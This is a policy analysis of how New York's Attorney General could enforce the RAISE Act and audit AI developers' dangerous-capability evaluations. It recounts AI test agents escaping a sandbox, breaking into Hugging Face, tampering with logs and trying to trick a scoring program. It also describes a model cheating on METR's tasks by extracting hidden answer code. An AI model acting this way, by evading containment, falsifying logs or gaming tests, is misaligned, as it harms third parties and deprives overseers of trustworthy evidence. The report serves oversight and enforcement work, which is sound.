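National Law Review reported that Albany ENT must get annual assessments from a third party and would pay $2.75 million in civil penalties, but the OAG says $2.25 million of that is money the practice must spend on its own security. OrthopedicsNY, a medical practice that lost data in 2023, must carry out annual risk assessments, according to Hunton's *New York Attorney General Reaches $500,000 Settlement with Orthopedics Practice*. PJ&A must pay another $9.7 million if it breaks its agreement or turns out to have misstated its finances, according to the 5–11 November edition of Crowell & Moring's *State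 AG News* (2026).

| Company | People affected | Payment | What supports the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albany ENT | 213,935 New Yorkers | $500,000 | Annual third-party assessments |
| OrthopedicsNY | Over 650,000 patients and employees | $500,000 | Annual risk assessments |
| 23andMe | 305,245 New Yorkers | Over $705,000 to New York | A data security advisory board at the nonprofit that bought the data |
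| BCHP and XTIUM | About 825,000 New Yorkers | $2.1 million to New York | A further $1.04 million to New York if BCHP violates the terms |
| PJ&A | 4.2 million New Yorkers | $300,000 to four states | A further $9.7 million if it violates the terms |

The published accounts of the BCHP settlement do not mention an outside assessor. The companies have to improve their logging and alerts, keep an inventory of private information and use reasonable login controls. The additional penalty gives BCHP a reason to comply only if someone would notice a violation, ideally before another breach revealed it.

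The OAG uses outside checkers in other kinds of cases too. In 2026 it settled with the discount chain Dollar General over register prices that were higher than shelf prices. According to the 15–21 October edition of Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026), the office reviewed more than 900 reports by weights and measures inspectors and sent secret shoppers to 11 stores, which overcharged them on about 14% of items. An independent auditor will make unannounced visits to every Dollar General store in New York twice a year.

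That approach would suit AI quite well. The office could collect other agencies' findings, run a small test of its own, and require the developer to pay for regular independent evaluations as part of a settlement. But testing an AI model takes more expertise than checking whether a scanner charges the price on the shelf. To write a useful testing requirement, someone at the OAG would have to know what a competent evaluation includes, and someone would have to read the evaluator's report and notice if the testing had been too weak.

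### Other states, experts and outside lawyers

The OAG often works with other states on large technology cases. It investigated PJ&A with Connecticut, Michigan and New Jersey, and the education technology company Illuminate with California and Connecticut, as the Connecticut Attorney General announced. The 23andMe settlement involved 43 attorneys general, including James.

Joint cases let states share costs and staff, and a company has more reason to settle if the alternative is dozens of separate lawsuits. But joint cases also make it harder to tell what New York's own staff can do. The announcement of the 23andMe settlement lists weaknesses in the company's login systems but does not attribute the analysis to any one state. New York's share of the $18 million settlement was about 4%, which may reflect the number of residents affected rather than who did the work, since New Yorkers were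 also about 4% of the victims.

California and Illinois would be natural partners for New York in AI cases. Both have laws similar to the RAISE Act, as Crowell & Moring noted, so their investigators might be studying the same developer's documents at the same time as New York's.

The OAG expected its cryptocurrency specialist to work with outside expert witnesses, but none of the accounts of the investigations and settlements above names a paid expert or an outside law firm, or gives a contract sum. New York's comptroller publishes state contracts in an online database, Open Book New York, but a payment to a consulting firm listed there may not show which case it was for. So these cases provide no public figure for estimating the cost of expert help in an AI case.

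### The office's earlier work on AI

The OAG began studying generative AI before the RAISE Act. On 12 April 2024 it held an all-day, invitation-only symposium at Cornell Tech, a graduate campus in New York City. According to the New York Attorney General's *OAG AI Symposium* (2024), the event was meant to bring together leading thinkers on generative AI and the law, with panels on near-term opportunities and risks, current regulation, and ideas for future regulation and enforcement.

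The office published a report on the symposium that August. Its announcement, in 100percentbronx's *Attorney General James Works to Protect New Yorkers* (2024), lists misinformation, privacy, automated decisions and health care among the subjects. Many of the panelists' suggestions were about disclosure, such as telling consumers when they are talking to an AI system and how a company uses their data. The panelists also discussed how existing laws on fraud, discrimination and data security could apply to AI, and generally agreed that government should oversee AI more closely.

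The announcement mentions testing once, in participants' observation that people have to adopt and test AI tools to some extent to understand and improve them. That is true of almost any software and has little to do with finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The announcement does not mention dangerous capability evaluations, thresholds or elicitation.

Some people at the OAG may have known about them. The symposium was meant to inform policy on a very broad subject, and a summary of panel discussions tends to reflect the panelists' interests. The office also had time to learn more before the RAISE Act passed, and according to Mondaq, the Act was drafted with the OAG's direct support. Lawyers who helped write rules about capability thresholds presumably learned what the term means. But judging whether a developer measured its model properly takes much more expertise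 than knowing that the developer should set a threshold.

In January 2026, the office came closer to addressing what a model can do when James and 34 other attorneys general wrote to xAI about its chatbot, Grok. Users had been altering ordinary photographs of women and children to make them sexually explicit. According to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Demands More Action from xAI to Stop Grok Chatbot*, the coalition wanted xAI to explain how it would ensure that Grok was "no longer capable" of producing such images.

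The OAG didn't claim to have tested Grok. James referred to "reports" of what it had produced, and the coalition put its questions to the company. There was a good reason not to test it, because testing a model for images of child sexual abuse could itself create illegal images. But if xAI had answered that Grok could no longer make the images, anyone checking that answer would have had to try hard to get around the new safeguards, which is called elicitation, and would have needed a lawful way to do it.

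### What the lack of AI testing cases shows

The public cases are good evidence that the OAG can analyze large datasets, test what a website does and find errors in a company's security records. They contain no example of its staff running a dangerous-capability evaluation, repeating a developer's evaluation or criticizing one in a lawsuit.

If no staff member is credited with a kind of technical work, that is only weak evidence that nobody at the office can do it. Reprints and news reports usually leave out the names of individual lawyers and analysts, even when an office supplies them. The OAG also keeps some of its work confidential. MuckRock's *Fluent/telcos net neutrality investigation* shows that the office refused a public records request about the fake comments case, saying that disclosure would interfere with investigations or court proceedings. If the bureau were testing a chatbot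 for a current investigation, the public would probably not know.

The lack of any public *case* is somewhat stronger evidence. The OAG tends to publicize its technical work. It turned both the credential-stuffing inquiry and the website tests into guides for businesses, and it would have had good reason to do the same with a serious test of an AI model. For example, someone who initially thought it 30% likely that the office had run such a test, and who gave the public an even chance of hearing about it if it had, should lower the 30% to about 18% after hearing nothing.

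Even if the office has never run a dangerous capability evaluation, it might still be able to learn how. It had little need to run one before the RAISE Act, because its cases were about stolen data, false claims and harm to consumers. It probably had no specialist in website tags either until it had a reason to look at them. A capable analyst can learn to inspect a website's tags in a few weeks, using a free browser, but learning to test whether a frontier model would help with weapons or cyberattacks would take much longer. The office would also need access to the model, computing time and people who know the weapons or the attacks.

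## Which RAISE Act violations could the office prove without testing a model?

The OAG could prove most violations of the RAISE Act from documents, dates and testimony. It would need an AI expert mainly when a company's promise was vague or when the two sides disagreed about how dangerous a model was.

The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets the Attorney General sue a large developer on four grounds. The table starts with the easiest to prove.

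| Violation | What the office must prove | Main evidence | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or incomplete document | The Act covers the company, which did not publish or send a required document | Saved copies of the website, release dates, state filings, revenue | A lawyer, plus a data scientist if the company disputes the model's size |
| Late or missing incident report | A critical safety incident happened, and the company did not report it within 72 hours of knowing enough | Alerts, staff messages, system logs, the state's filing records | An analyst who can read logs, plus an AI expert if the incident is a model's deception |
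| Failure to follow the framework | The company promised something in its framework and did not do it | The version in force, test logs, approvals, testimony | An analyst for a specific promise, an AI expert for a vague one |
| False statement about catastrophic risk | The statement was materially false or misleading, and was dishonest or unreasonable | Public statements, internal test results, emails | A lawyer if the company's own records contradict it, otherwise an AI expert |

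### Missing or incomplete documents

The office first has to show that the Act covers the company. That should be easy for the best-known developers, because a company that registers as a large frontier developer has largely conceded that it is covered. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register.

A company closer to the threshold of 10^26 operations might dispute the size of its model. For example, training for 150 days on 20,000 chips that each averaged 400 trillion operations a second would take about 1.04 × 10^26 operations. If the true average was 4% lower, the total would fall just below the threshold. A RAD data scientist could calculate the total from the training records without knowing what the model can do.

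A covered company that has published no framework would have little room to dispute the violation. Proving that a framework is incomplete takes slightly more work. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must describe "in detail", including capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models inside the company. Any lawyer can spot a missing subject, but it is harder to say whether two paragraphs on a subject amount to "detail", because the Act does not define the word.

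The office could prove transparency report violations mostly by comparing dates, since a company has to publish the report no later than the model's release. The company's framework also has to explain how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so the office could hold the company to that rule if it argued that an update was too small.

Large developers must also send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, these summaries are currently due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. A company that made no assessment may have nothing to send, in which case the office should check whether the company promised one in its framework.

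The company may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted versions for five years. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, a law-firm summary from December 2025, listed a duty to make those versions available to the Attorney General. The final text has no such duty, so the office would have to subpoena the unredacted versions.

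### Late incident reports

The 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by putting off its conclusion. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that Governor Hochul had proposed California's approach, which requires a report only once an incident has definitely happened, but that legislators got the stricter rule into the deal.

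If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering the risk.

The office would have to reconstruct who knew what, and when. National Law Review advises companies to record when staff learned the relevant facts, who assessed the event and when they made reporting decisions. An investigator would subpoena those records, along with automatic alerts and chat messages. The bureau already does similar work in data breach cases, where companies also have deadlines for telling the state.

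But the office must also prove that the event was a critical safety incident. Most of the definitions require actual harm, which the office can prove with hospital records or repair bills. The exception is a model's deception of its developer, which counts even without injury or damage. The office would have to prove that the deception revealed a greater catastrophic risk, and it couldn't do that with a log file alone.

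A company might also reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, not report it, and later turn out to have been wrong. Route Fifty described the reporting duty as covering reasonable belief. Read strictly, though, the Act requires companies to report *incidents* and uses reasonable belief only to set the deadline, so the company would have broken no rule. A court may have to decide which reading is correct.

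### Breaking a promise in the framework

How hard this is to prove depends almost entirely on how the company wrote its framework. Suppose the framework contains this promise: "Before release, we will run our 40-task network intrusion test on the final model, 50 times per task, and our safety committee will approve the results." The office can check every part of that from records, which should show 2,000 runs, all on the released version, and an approval dated before the release. If the logs show only 1,600 runs, the company has broken its promise, even if the other 400 would have changed nothing.

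Suppose instead that the framework promises only "appropriate testing for cyber risks". The same logs still show 1,600 runs, but not whether that was enough, whether the tasks were hard enough or whether the model had suitable tools. Someone has to explain to the judge what competent testers do and why this company's work fell short, and the company will have its own expert who disagrees.

The office could narrow that gap with the company's own documents. A framework has to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, so it may name a standard that helps define "appropriate." If internal guidance from the company's engineers said that a proper test takes at least two weeks, and managers allowed three days, the office could argue from the engineers' standard instead of supplying its own. An expert would still strengthen the case,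 but the office would no longer depend entirely on one.

An earlier version of the Act would have made this much easier. It required companies to state their requirements specifically enough for others to readily determine whether they had followed them, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The final text omits that rule. It still requires companies to describe things "in detail," but this is a weaker demand for specificity, and a company worried about lawsuits has a reason to write vaguely.

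California has already had a dispute of this kind. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the state's AI safety law when it released a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it. According to Fortune (2026), the company said a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety commitments. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. An enforcement lawyer would want to know how OpenAI's staff had understood the language before the release, since an interpretation that first appeared alongside the new model would be less convincing.

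A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so for up to a month the public version may differ from the one the company says it is following. If a company skipped a test and claims it had already dropped the requirement, the office should ask for a dated record of that decision.

### False statements and the good-faith defense

The ban on false or misleading statements also covers what a large developer says about its compliance with its own framework. These statements are usually easier to check than claims about risk. If a company skips a test it promised and then announces that it followed its framework, it commits two violations, and the office can prove both with the same logs.

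A claim about risk, such as "our model gives attackers no meaningful help", is much harder to disprove. Direct proof would require someone skilled to test the model or find a serious fault in the company's tests. But the office may not need direct proof if an internal report found that the model did help attackers, because it can compare the report with the public statement. A statement can also mislead without being false, as when a company publishes three low test scores and leaves out a fourth, alarming one. A lawyer can explain to a judge why that omission is misleading.

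The good-faith defense works only if a statement was both sincere and reasonable. An executive who knew about the alarming score can't claim good faith. One who sincerely believed the model was safe, but never asked whether anybody had tested it, may have been unreasonable. The Act doesn't specify which side has the burden of proof on either point.

The office would struggle most to prove a violation by a developer that ran weak tests in good faith. The developer's emails would show that its staff believed the low scores, so the case would depend on an expert's view of the tests. This gap is worrying because a developer that is honestly mistaken about a model could be at least as dangerous as one that lies about it.

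The RAISE Act has no good-faith exception for missing documents, late reports or failures to follow a framework. A company that departs from its framework because it misread it is still liable, though a judge might set a low penalty.

### How the penalties work

Penalties on all four grounds are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Within those caps, the amount depends on the violation's severity, so even a case that is easy to prove could involve technical disputes. A judge who finds that a company skipped 400 runs may want to know how much those runs mattered, and the office would need someone who could answer.

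The Act also has no rule for counting violations. Suppose a company skipped four of the tests in its framework. If each skipped test is a separate violation, the maximum penalty is $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other three, or $10 million in total. If the four omissions are a single failure to follow the framework, the maximum is $1 million. A court might also decide that "subsequent" violations are only those that come after an earlier finding against the company. The office therefore has good reason to list each broken promise separately, even if the company has an incentive to argue that there was only one violation.

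A developer may argue that another person or factor was responsible for any harm. That argument could affect severity, but it's a weak defense against a charge of late reporting, since the developer has to report the incident regardless of who caused it.

### No audit and no right to test

The December 2025 summary in Mondaq also listed an annual audit by an independent third party, but the final text does not require one. A large developer only has to disclose how it uses outside evaluators. If it uses none, saying so in a transparency report would seem to be enough, unless it had promised more in its framework.

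Illinois does require independent audits, under a law that also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers. If a developer operates in both states, the OAG could subpoena the Illinois audit or ask Illinois officials to share it. The audit might be one of the cheapest sources of expert criticism available to New York.

The Act also gives no state body the right to test a model. DIGIT can add reporting and publication requirements, and the Act's examples include information about past incidents and copies of frameworks. A rule forcing companies to hand over models for testing would go well beyond those examples, and a developer would probably challenge it.

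The OAG has two other ways to get access to a model. Its staff can use a released model as any customer can, within the company's limits. Once the office has sued, New York's ordinary discovery rules also let it ask to inspect and test things the other side holds. The company would probably object that access to an unprotected model was too risky, and a judge would have to decide. Neither option helps much before a lawsuit if the company has never released the model.

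### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. New York can't penalize OpenAI for this under the RAISE Act, which was not yet in force. But the break-in is the best real event for trying out the Act's definitions.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company had confined the models to an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service for fetching software. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and eventually reached a machine with internet access. They then attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the test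 answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The attack began on 11 July, and Hugging Face ended it two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the later dates. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI asked whether it was affected. On 19 July OpenAI identified the attack on its internal software service and began to investigate, and on 20 July it realized that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced this the next day.

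#### Would the Act have covered the model?

OpenAI is a large developer, but the office would also have to show that the Act covered the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. That suggests the research model was above the computing threshold, and training records would confirm this.

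The link to New York is less certain. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the internal model, according to CyberScoop. The office might have to show that some of them worked in New York, or argue that the model was "operating" there when it attacked a company headquartered in New York City.

#### Was it a critical safety incident?

Two of the Act's definitions, which cover tampering with or theft of a frontier model's weights and loss of control of a model, require a death or injury. The published accounts mention neither, which rules out both definitions, even though OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents.

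Another definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The agents' conduct fits much of it, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But access to 41 servers is very unlikely to have cost anything near the Act's $1 billion threshold, and a fall in a company's share price would not count toward it because the Act excludes lost equity value. The office could argue that smaller harm from the same kind of risk is enough, but the more natural reading is that the catastrophe itself has to happen.

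That leaves deception, which is a much closer question. The office would have to prove four things:

- **The model used deceptive techniques against its developer.** Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that agents spent days trying to trick the program that scored the test, and tried to tamper with logs. That looks like deception. Exploiting a software flaw to escape probably doesn't, by itself.
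- **It did so to subvert controls or monitoring.** OpenAI could reply that a scoring program measures performance and controls nothing, and that the agents wanted a better score. The log tampering is better evidence for the office, particularly if OpenAI's security staff relied on the same logs.
- **It happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".** OpenAI was running an evaluation, but of hacking ability. It had not set out to see whether the models would deceive it.
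- **The deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.** Records can't settle this.

KQED reported that California's law, which has a similar rule, excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. New York's exclusion is narrower, because it depends on what the evaluators designed the test to bring out. OpenAI could argue that telling a model to hack, with its filters off, invites it to get around controls. The office would probably have the better argument, because OpenAI had told the models to attack practice targets and had built barriers to contain them.

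Either side could win the dispute over increased risk, and a judge could not settle it by looking at timestamps. The office's expert might testify that agents that can work together to break out of one company and into another could do far worse damage to a hospital or a power grid. OpenAI's expert could answer that the released models keep their filters, that the harm was limited, and that the tampering is stronger evidence of cheating on tests than of a risk of mass death.

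California officials took the narrower view. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI would certainly cite this testimony in New York, but it doesn't bind a New York court, and the official gave it more than two weeks before the outside investigators published their findings about the logs.

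#### When would the clock have started?

The attack would have started the reporting period on 11 July only if OpenAI had learned about it then. The period most likely began on 20 July, when the company linked its models to the attack on Hugging Face, which would put the deadline on 23 July. But deception of a developer can be reportable even without an outside victim. If OpenAI had already found signs of deception in its own network on 19 July, it would have had to report by 22 July. California's 15-day period, counted from 20 July, would have ended on 4 August.

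OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July came before both of those New York deadlines. The announcement was not a report to the state, but a company that could write it could also have filed the short statement the Act requires, then amended it as it learned more.

To prove that OpenAI reported late, the office would probably need to show that the reporting period began before 20 July. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* identifies two possible earlier dates from OpenAI's technical report. An internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Neither event necessarily revealed deception or a greater catastrophic risk. The period could also have begun after 20 July, if OpenAI discovered the log tampering only during its review. The office would need the internal messages from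 May to August to establish the date.

#### An easier case from the same facts

The May and June warnings might be more useful in a case about OpenAI's framework. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If a company had promised to stop any test in which a model escaped, but continued one after an alert, the office could prove the violation with the alert, the framework and the test log. It would not have to show that anyone was in danger. The office would still need an expert if the company had promised only to "respond appropriately".

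The Act does not require companies to watch models for break-ins during training and testing. OpenAI asked California in August to add such a requirement to its law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Until New York adopts a similar requirement, the office can enforce only the monitoring a company has promised.

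The transparency-report rules would not have helped much either. They apply when a company makes a model available to outsiders, and OpenAI did not intend to release the model that did most of the damage.

The office could also use laws other than the Act. Legal 500 reported that a few states have sued or are considering suits over AI agents that intruded into other companies' websites, mostly under general consumer protection laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Mondaq listed among the OAG's possible tools, may be less useful because it generally deals with intentional access, and OpenAI would answer that nobody there meant its agents to enter Hugging Face.

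## What would it take to check a developer's dangerous capability evaluation?

A data scientist with the raw results of a developer's safety test could check the arithmetic within weeks. Judging the test itself requires someone who has run similar tests and, if it measures weapons-related capabilities, also an expert in the weapon involved. The OAG would need these people whenever a RAISE Act case depended on whether testing was good enough.

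In an evaluation, the developer chooses a harm to test for, picks tasks that stand in for that harm, sets up the model, scores its work, compares the score with what people can do, allows for chance, and applies a threshold. A mistake at any step can make a dangerous model look harmless.

### The threat and the tasks

A threat model describes who might cause the harm, what they already know and what they would want from the AI. A novice who wants to make a known virus poses a different threat from a well-funded team designing a new one. Anthropic (2026) distinguishes between these threats in its account of Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September. The company treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons, but concluded that it does not cross the threshold for new ones.

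At this step, the misstatement to look for is a claim broader than the test. A company that had studied only new weapons could not fairly announce that its model "gives no help with biological weapons". A careful lawyer can catch that by comparing the announcement with the test's description.

The choice of tasks is harder to check. Nobody can ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so every task is a substitute. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. A trial like this measures planning but can't show whether anyone has the manual skill to carry out the plan.

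Checking a developer's evaluation takes someone who knows the field well enough to notice when a task leaves out the hard part, or when a model fails for an irrelevant reason. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, saw the second problem in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems. But the model got stuck on the simulation's ordinary IT systems, so its failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial ones. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed the attack in three of ten attempts.

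### Elicitation and safeguards

Models read and write text in small chunks called tokens, and a tester can limit how long a model works by capping the number of tokens. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its simulated attacks, and the best model was still improving when it reached the cap.

For its shorter hacking tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens, one-fortieth as many. It uses this cap to compare new models with old ones, and warns that the cap understates what the models can do. A developer might have an equally good reason for a low cap, but it would be misleading to present the capped score as evidence of what an attacker could achieve.

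An investigator should therefore ask for the scores at several budgets. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, the company has not found the model's limit. Any data scientist can plot these scores, but only someone who has built such tests is likely to know whether better tools or clearer instructions would have raised the scores at every budget.

Companies can also misreport the conditions by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 originally listed "a 1M token limit" for one test. Six days after publication, the company voluntarily corrected this to "an unlimited token budget". A reader of the original document had little chance of finding the mistake, but someone with the logs could have found it as soon as a run passed one million tokens.

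The developer also has to decide whether to test the model with its safeguards on or off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. Fable has additional safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. A test of Fable would measure the model and its safeguards together, so a low score would not show what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards.

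An analyst would need to check whether the company tested a version with safeguards and presented the score as the model's underlying ability. The analyst would also need to check whether the company tested an early version without safeguards and then released a stronger one. The logs are enough to check both if they include the exact version and settings for every run.

### Scoring when the model cheats

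In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had to decide what to do with a model that kept cheating, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was measuring the model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

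METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task did not allow. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the result depended on how it scored those attempts:

- If METR counted them as failures, which is its standard method, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours.
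- If it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours.

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same model and the same runs. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

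The other two methods, counting the answer as a failure or as a success, are both defensible. A model that gets the answer through a hole in the test software has not shown that it can do the task, so a failure seems right, but that understates its ability if it could have done the task without the hole. Counting the answer as a success overstates the model's programming skill, although finding the hole is relevant to whether it can hack.

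METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards once a model's time horizon reaches 50 hours. The developer could report 11.3 hours and release the model, although the other two methods would put it above the threshold. In an enforcement case, the office would need to determine whether the company had chosen its scoring method before it saw the results. A lawyer can establish that from dated documents, but the office would need a software engineer to read the transcripts and check whether testers had labeled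 individual attempts correctly.

Sometimes an AI model does the labeling. ExploitGym, a public test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, relies on a model to confirm that each successful attack used the intended flaw. Anthropic disclosed that when it ran the test on Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 was also the judge. Its decisions may have been accurate, but a model might repeat its own mistakes when it checks its own work, so an investigator would want a security researcher to regrade a random sample of them.

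### How much could be chance?

AISI's other simulated attack, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from scouting a corporate network to taking it over completely. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In April, Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. In May, a version saved later in the model's development finished it in 6 of 10.

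The success rate appears to have doubled. With only ten attempts each, though, luck could explain much of the difference. A common way to show this is the Wilson interval, which gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a success rate of *p* in *n* attempts, the interval is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

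where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10, this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it is about 31% to 83%.

The two ranges overlap a great deal, but that doesn't prove the versions were equally good, so a statistician would also compare the two versions directly. Two equally capable versions would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

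Still, the results show that both versions can complete the attack, because each genuinely succeeded at least once, so a developer could not truthfully say that the April version was unable to. It also couldn't confidently claim that the April version would usually fail, because a true success rate of 60% fits the data. The newer version is probably better, but the best evidence is that it completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier version never did.

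Ten failures in ten attempts are weak evidence that a model can't do a task, because the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate still extends to 28%. An attacker who could try many times would need only a far lower success rate.

These intervals account only for chance, not for poor tools or a low token cap. They also don't show how a model would perform in a real company's network. AISI gave the model access to the simulated network at the start, used no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it could attack well-defended systems.

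RAD's data scientists could do these calculations. They should look for a percentage published without the number of attempts, a best result the company presents as typical, or a small difference it describes as an improvement.

### Comparing the model with people

A score often means little without a human comparison. AISI rates each of its short hacking tasks by how long an expert would need, but it had timed experts on only a little over a third of them. The other times are expert estimates. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI had few measured times for those. AISI discloses all of this, but a developer that presented such estimates as measurements would mislead readers.

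For biological weapons, the more important comparison is between people who have a model's help and people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. A random half could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The rest had the internet without AI.

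Participants used harmless materials to work on five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main question was how many would complete all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI help did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial could easily have missed a real effect because there were so few successes. The researchers had planned its size expecting success rates of about 40% and 19%. They calculated that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have detected this only about 36% of the time.

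The group with AI help did better on four of the five individual tasks. In an analysis designed after the trial, the researchers combined all five and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a 26% reduction to a 162% increase in the chance of success. This doesn't contradict the main result, because the two figures measure different things and both are very uncertain.

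A developer could truthfully say that the trial found no significant difference in how many people completed the central tasks, but not that it proved AI gives no help. A critic who claimed that AI had raised success by 40% would also be overstating the result.

The result can also depend on which participants are counted. Before seeing any results, Hong and colleagues chose to include everyone in the trial in their main analysis. In that group, 68.8% of those with AI help succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. An enforcer should therefore ask which group the testers chose for the main analysis before they saw any results.

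The researchers also cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original target after the sessions had ended. They made the change before they knew which participants had used AI, and explained that the original target was unrealistic given the amount of material they had supplied. A change like that in a company's records might look like tampering. A lawyer could verify the order of events, but would need a biologist to confirm the explanation.

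The trial is also a poor guide to the worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyze, and those models date from mid-2025. The researchers warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. A company that relied on it in 2027 to reassure the public about a much stronger model would have to justify doing so.

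### What an outsider can verify in a system card

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic also publishes summaries, and the one for Claude Opus 5.5 includes several claims an enforcer might want to check.

| Anthropic's claim | What a reader can check | What else an investigator would need |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored 55.8% on real problems that Anthropic's engineers had solved, and a model able to replace research staff would score 85% | Whether Anthropic used the same 85% line for earlier models | The problems, the run logs and an experienced evaluator |
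| The tests ran without the safeguards in its products | Whether the full card describes the same setup | Logs that record the model version and settings |
| METR's testing was consistent with Anthropic's view that the model is not close to replacing research staff | Whether METR has published anything that disagrees | METR's findings and what access it had |
| Expert testers found weaknesses that keep the model below the threshold for new weapons | Whether those weaknesses are relevant to the threshold | The testers' notes and independent weapons experts |

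Chance is unlikely to explain why the model scored below the threshold in the first claim. If the test had 100 problems and the model tried each one once, the 95% interval around 55.8% would be about 46% to 65%, well short of 85%. A skeptic would ask whether the model had suitable tools and enough time, and why the threshold is 85%. Anthropic chose that figure using its own judgment, as the RAISE Act allows, so the best question for the office to ask is whether Anthropic set the threshold before it knew the score.

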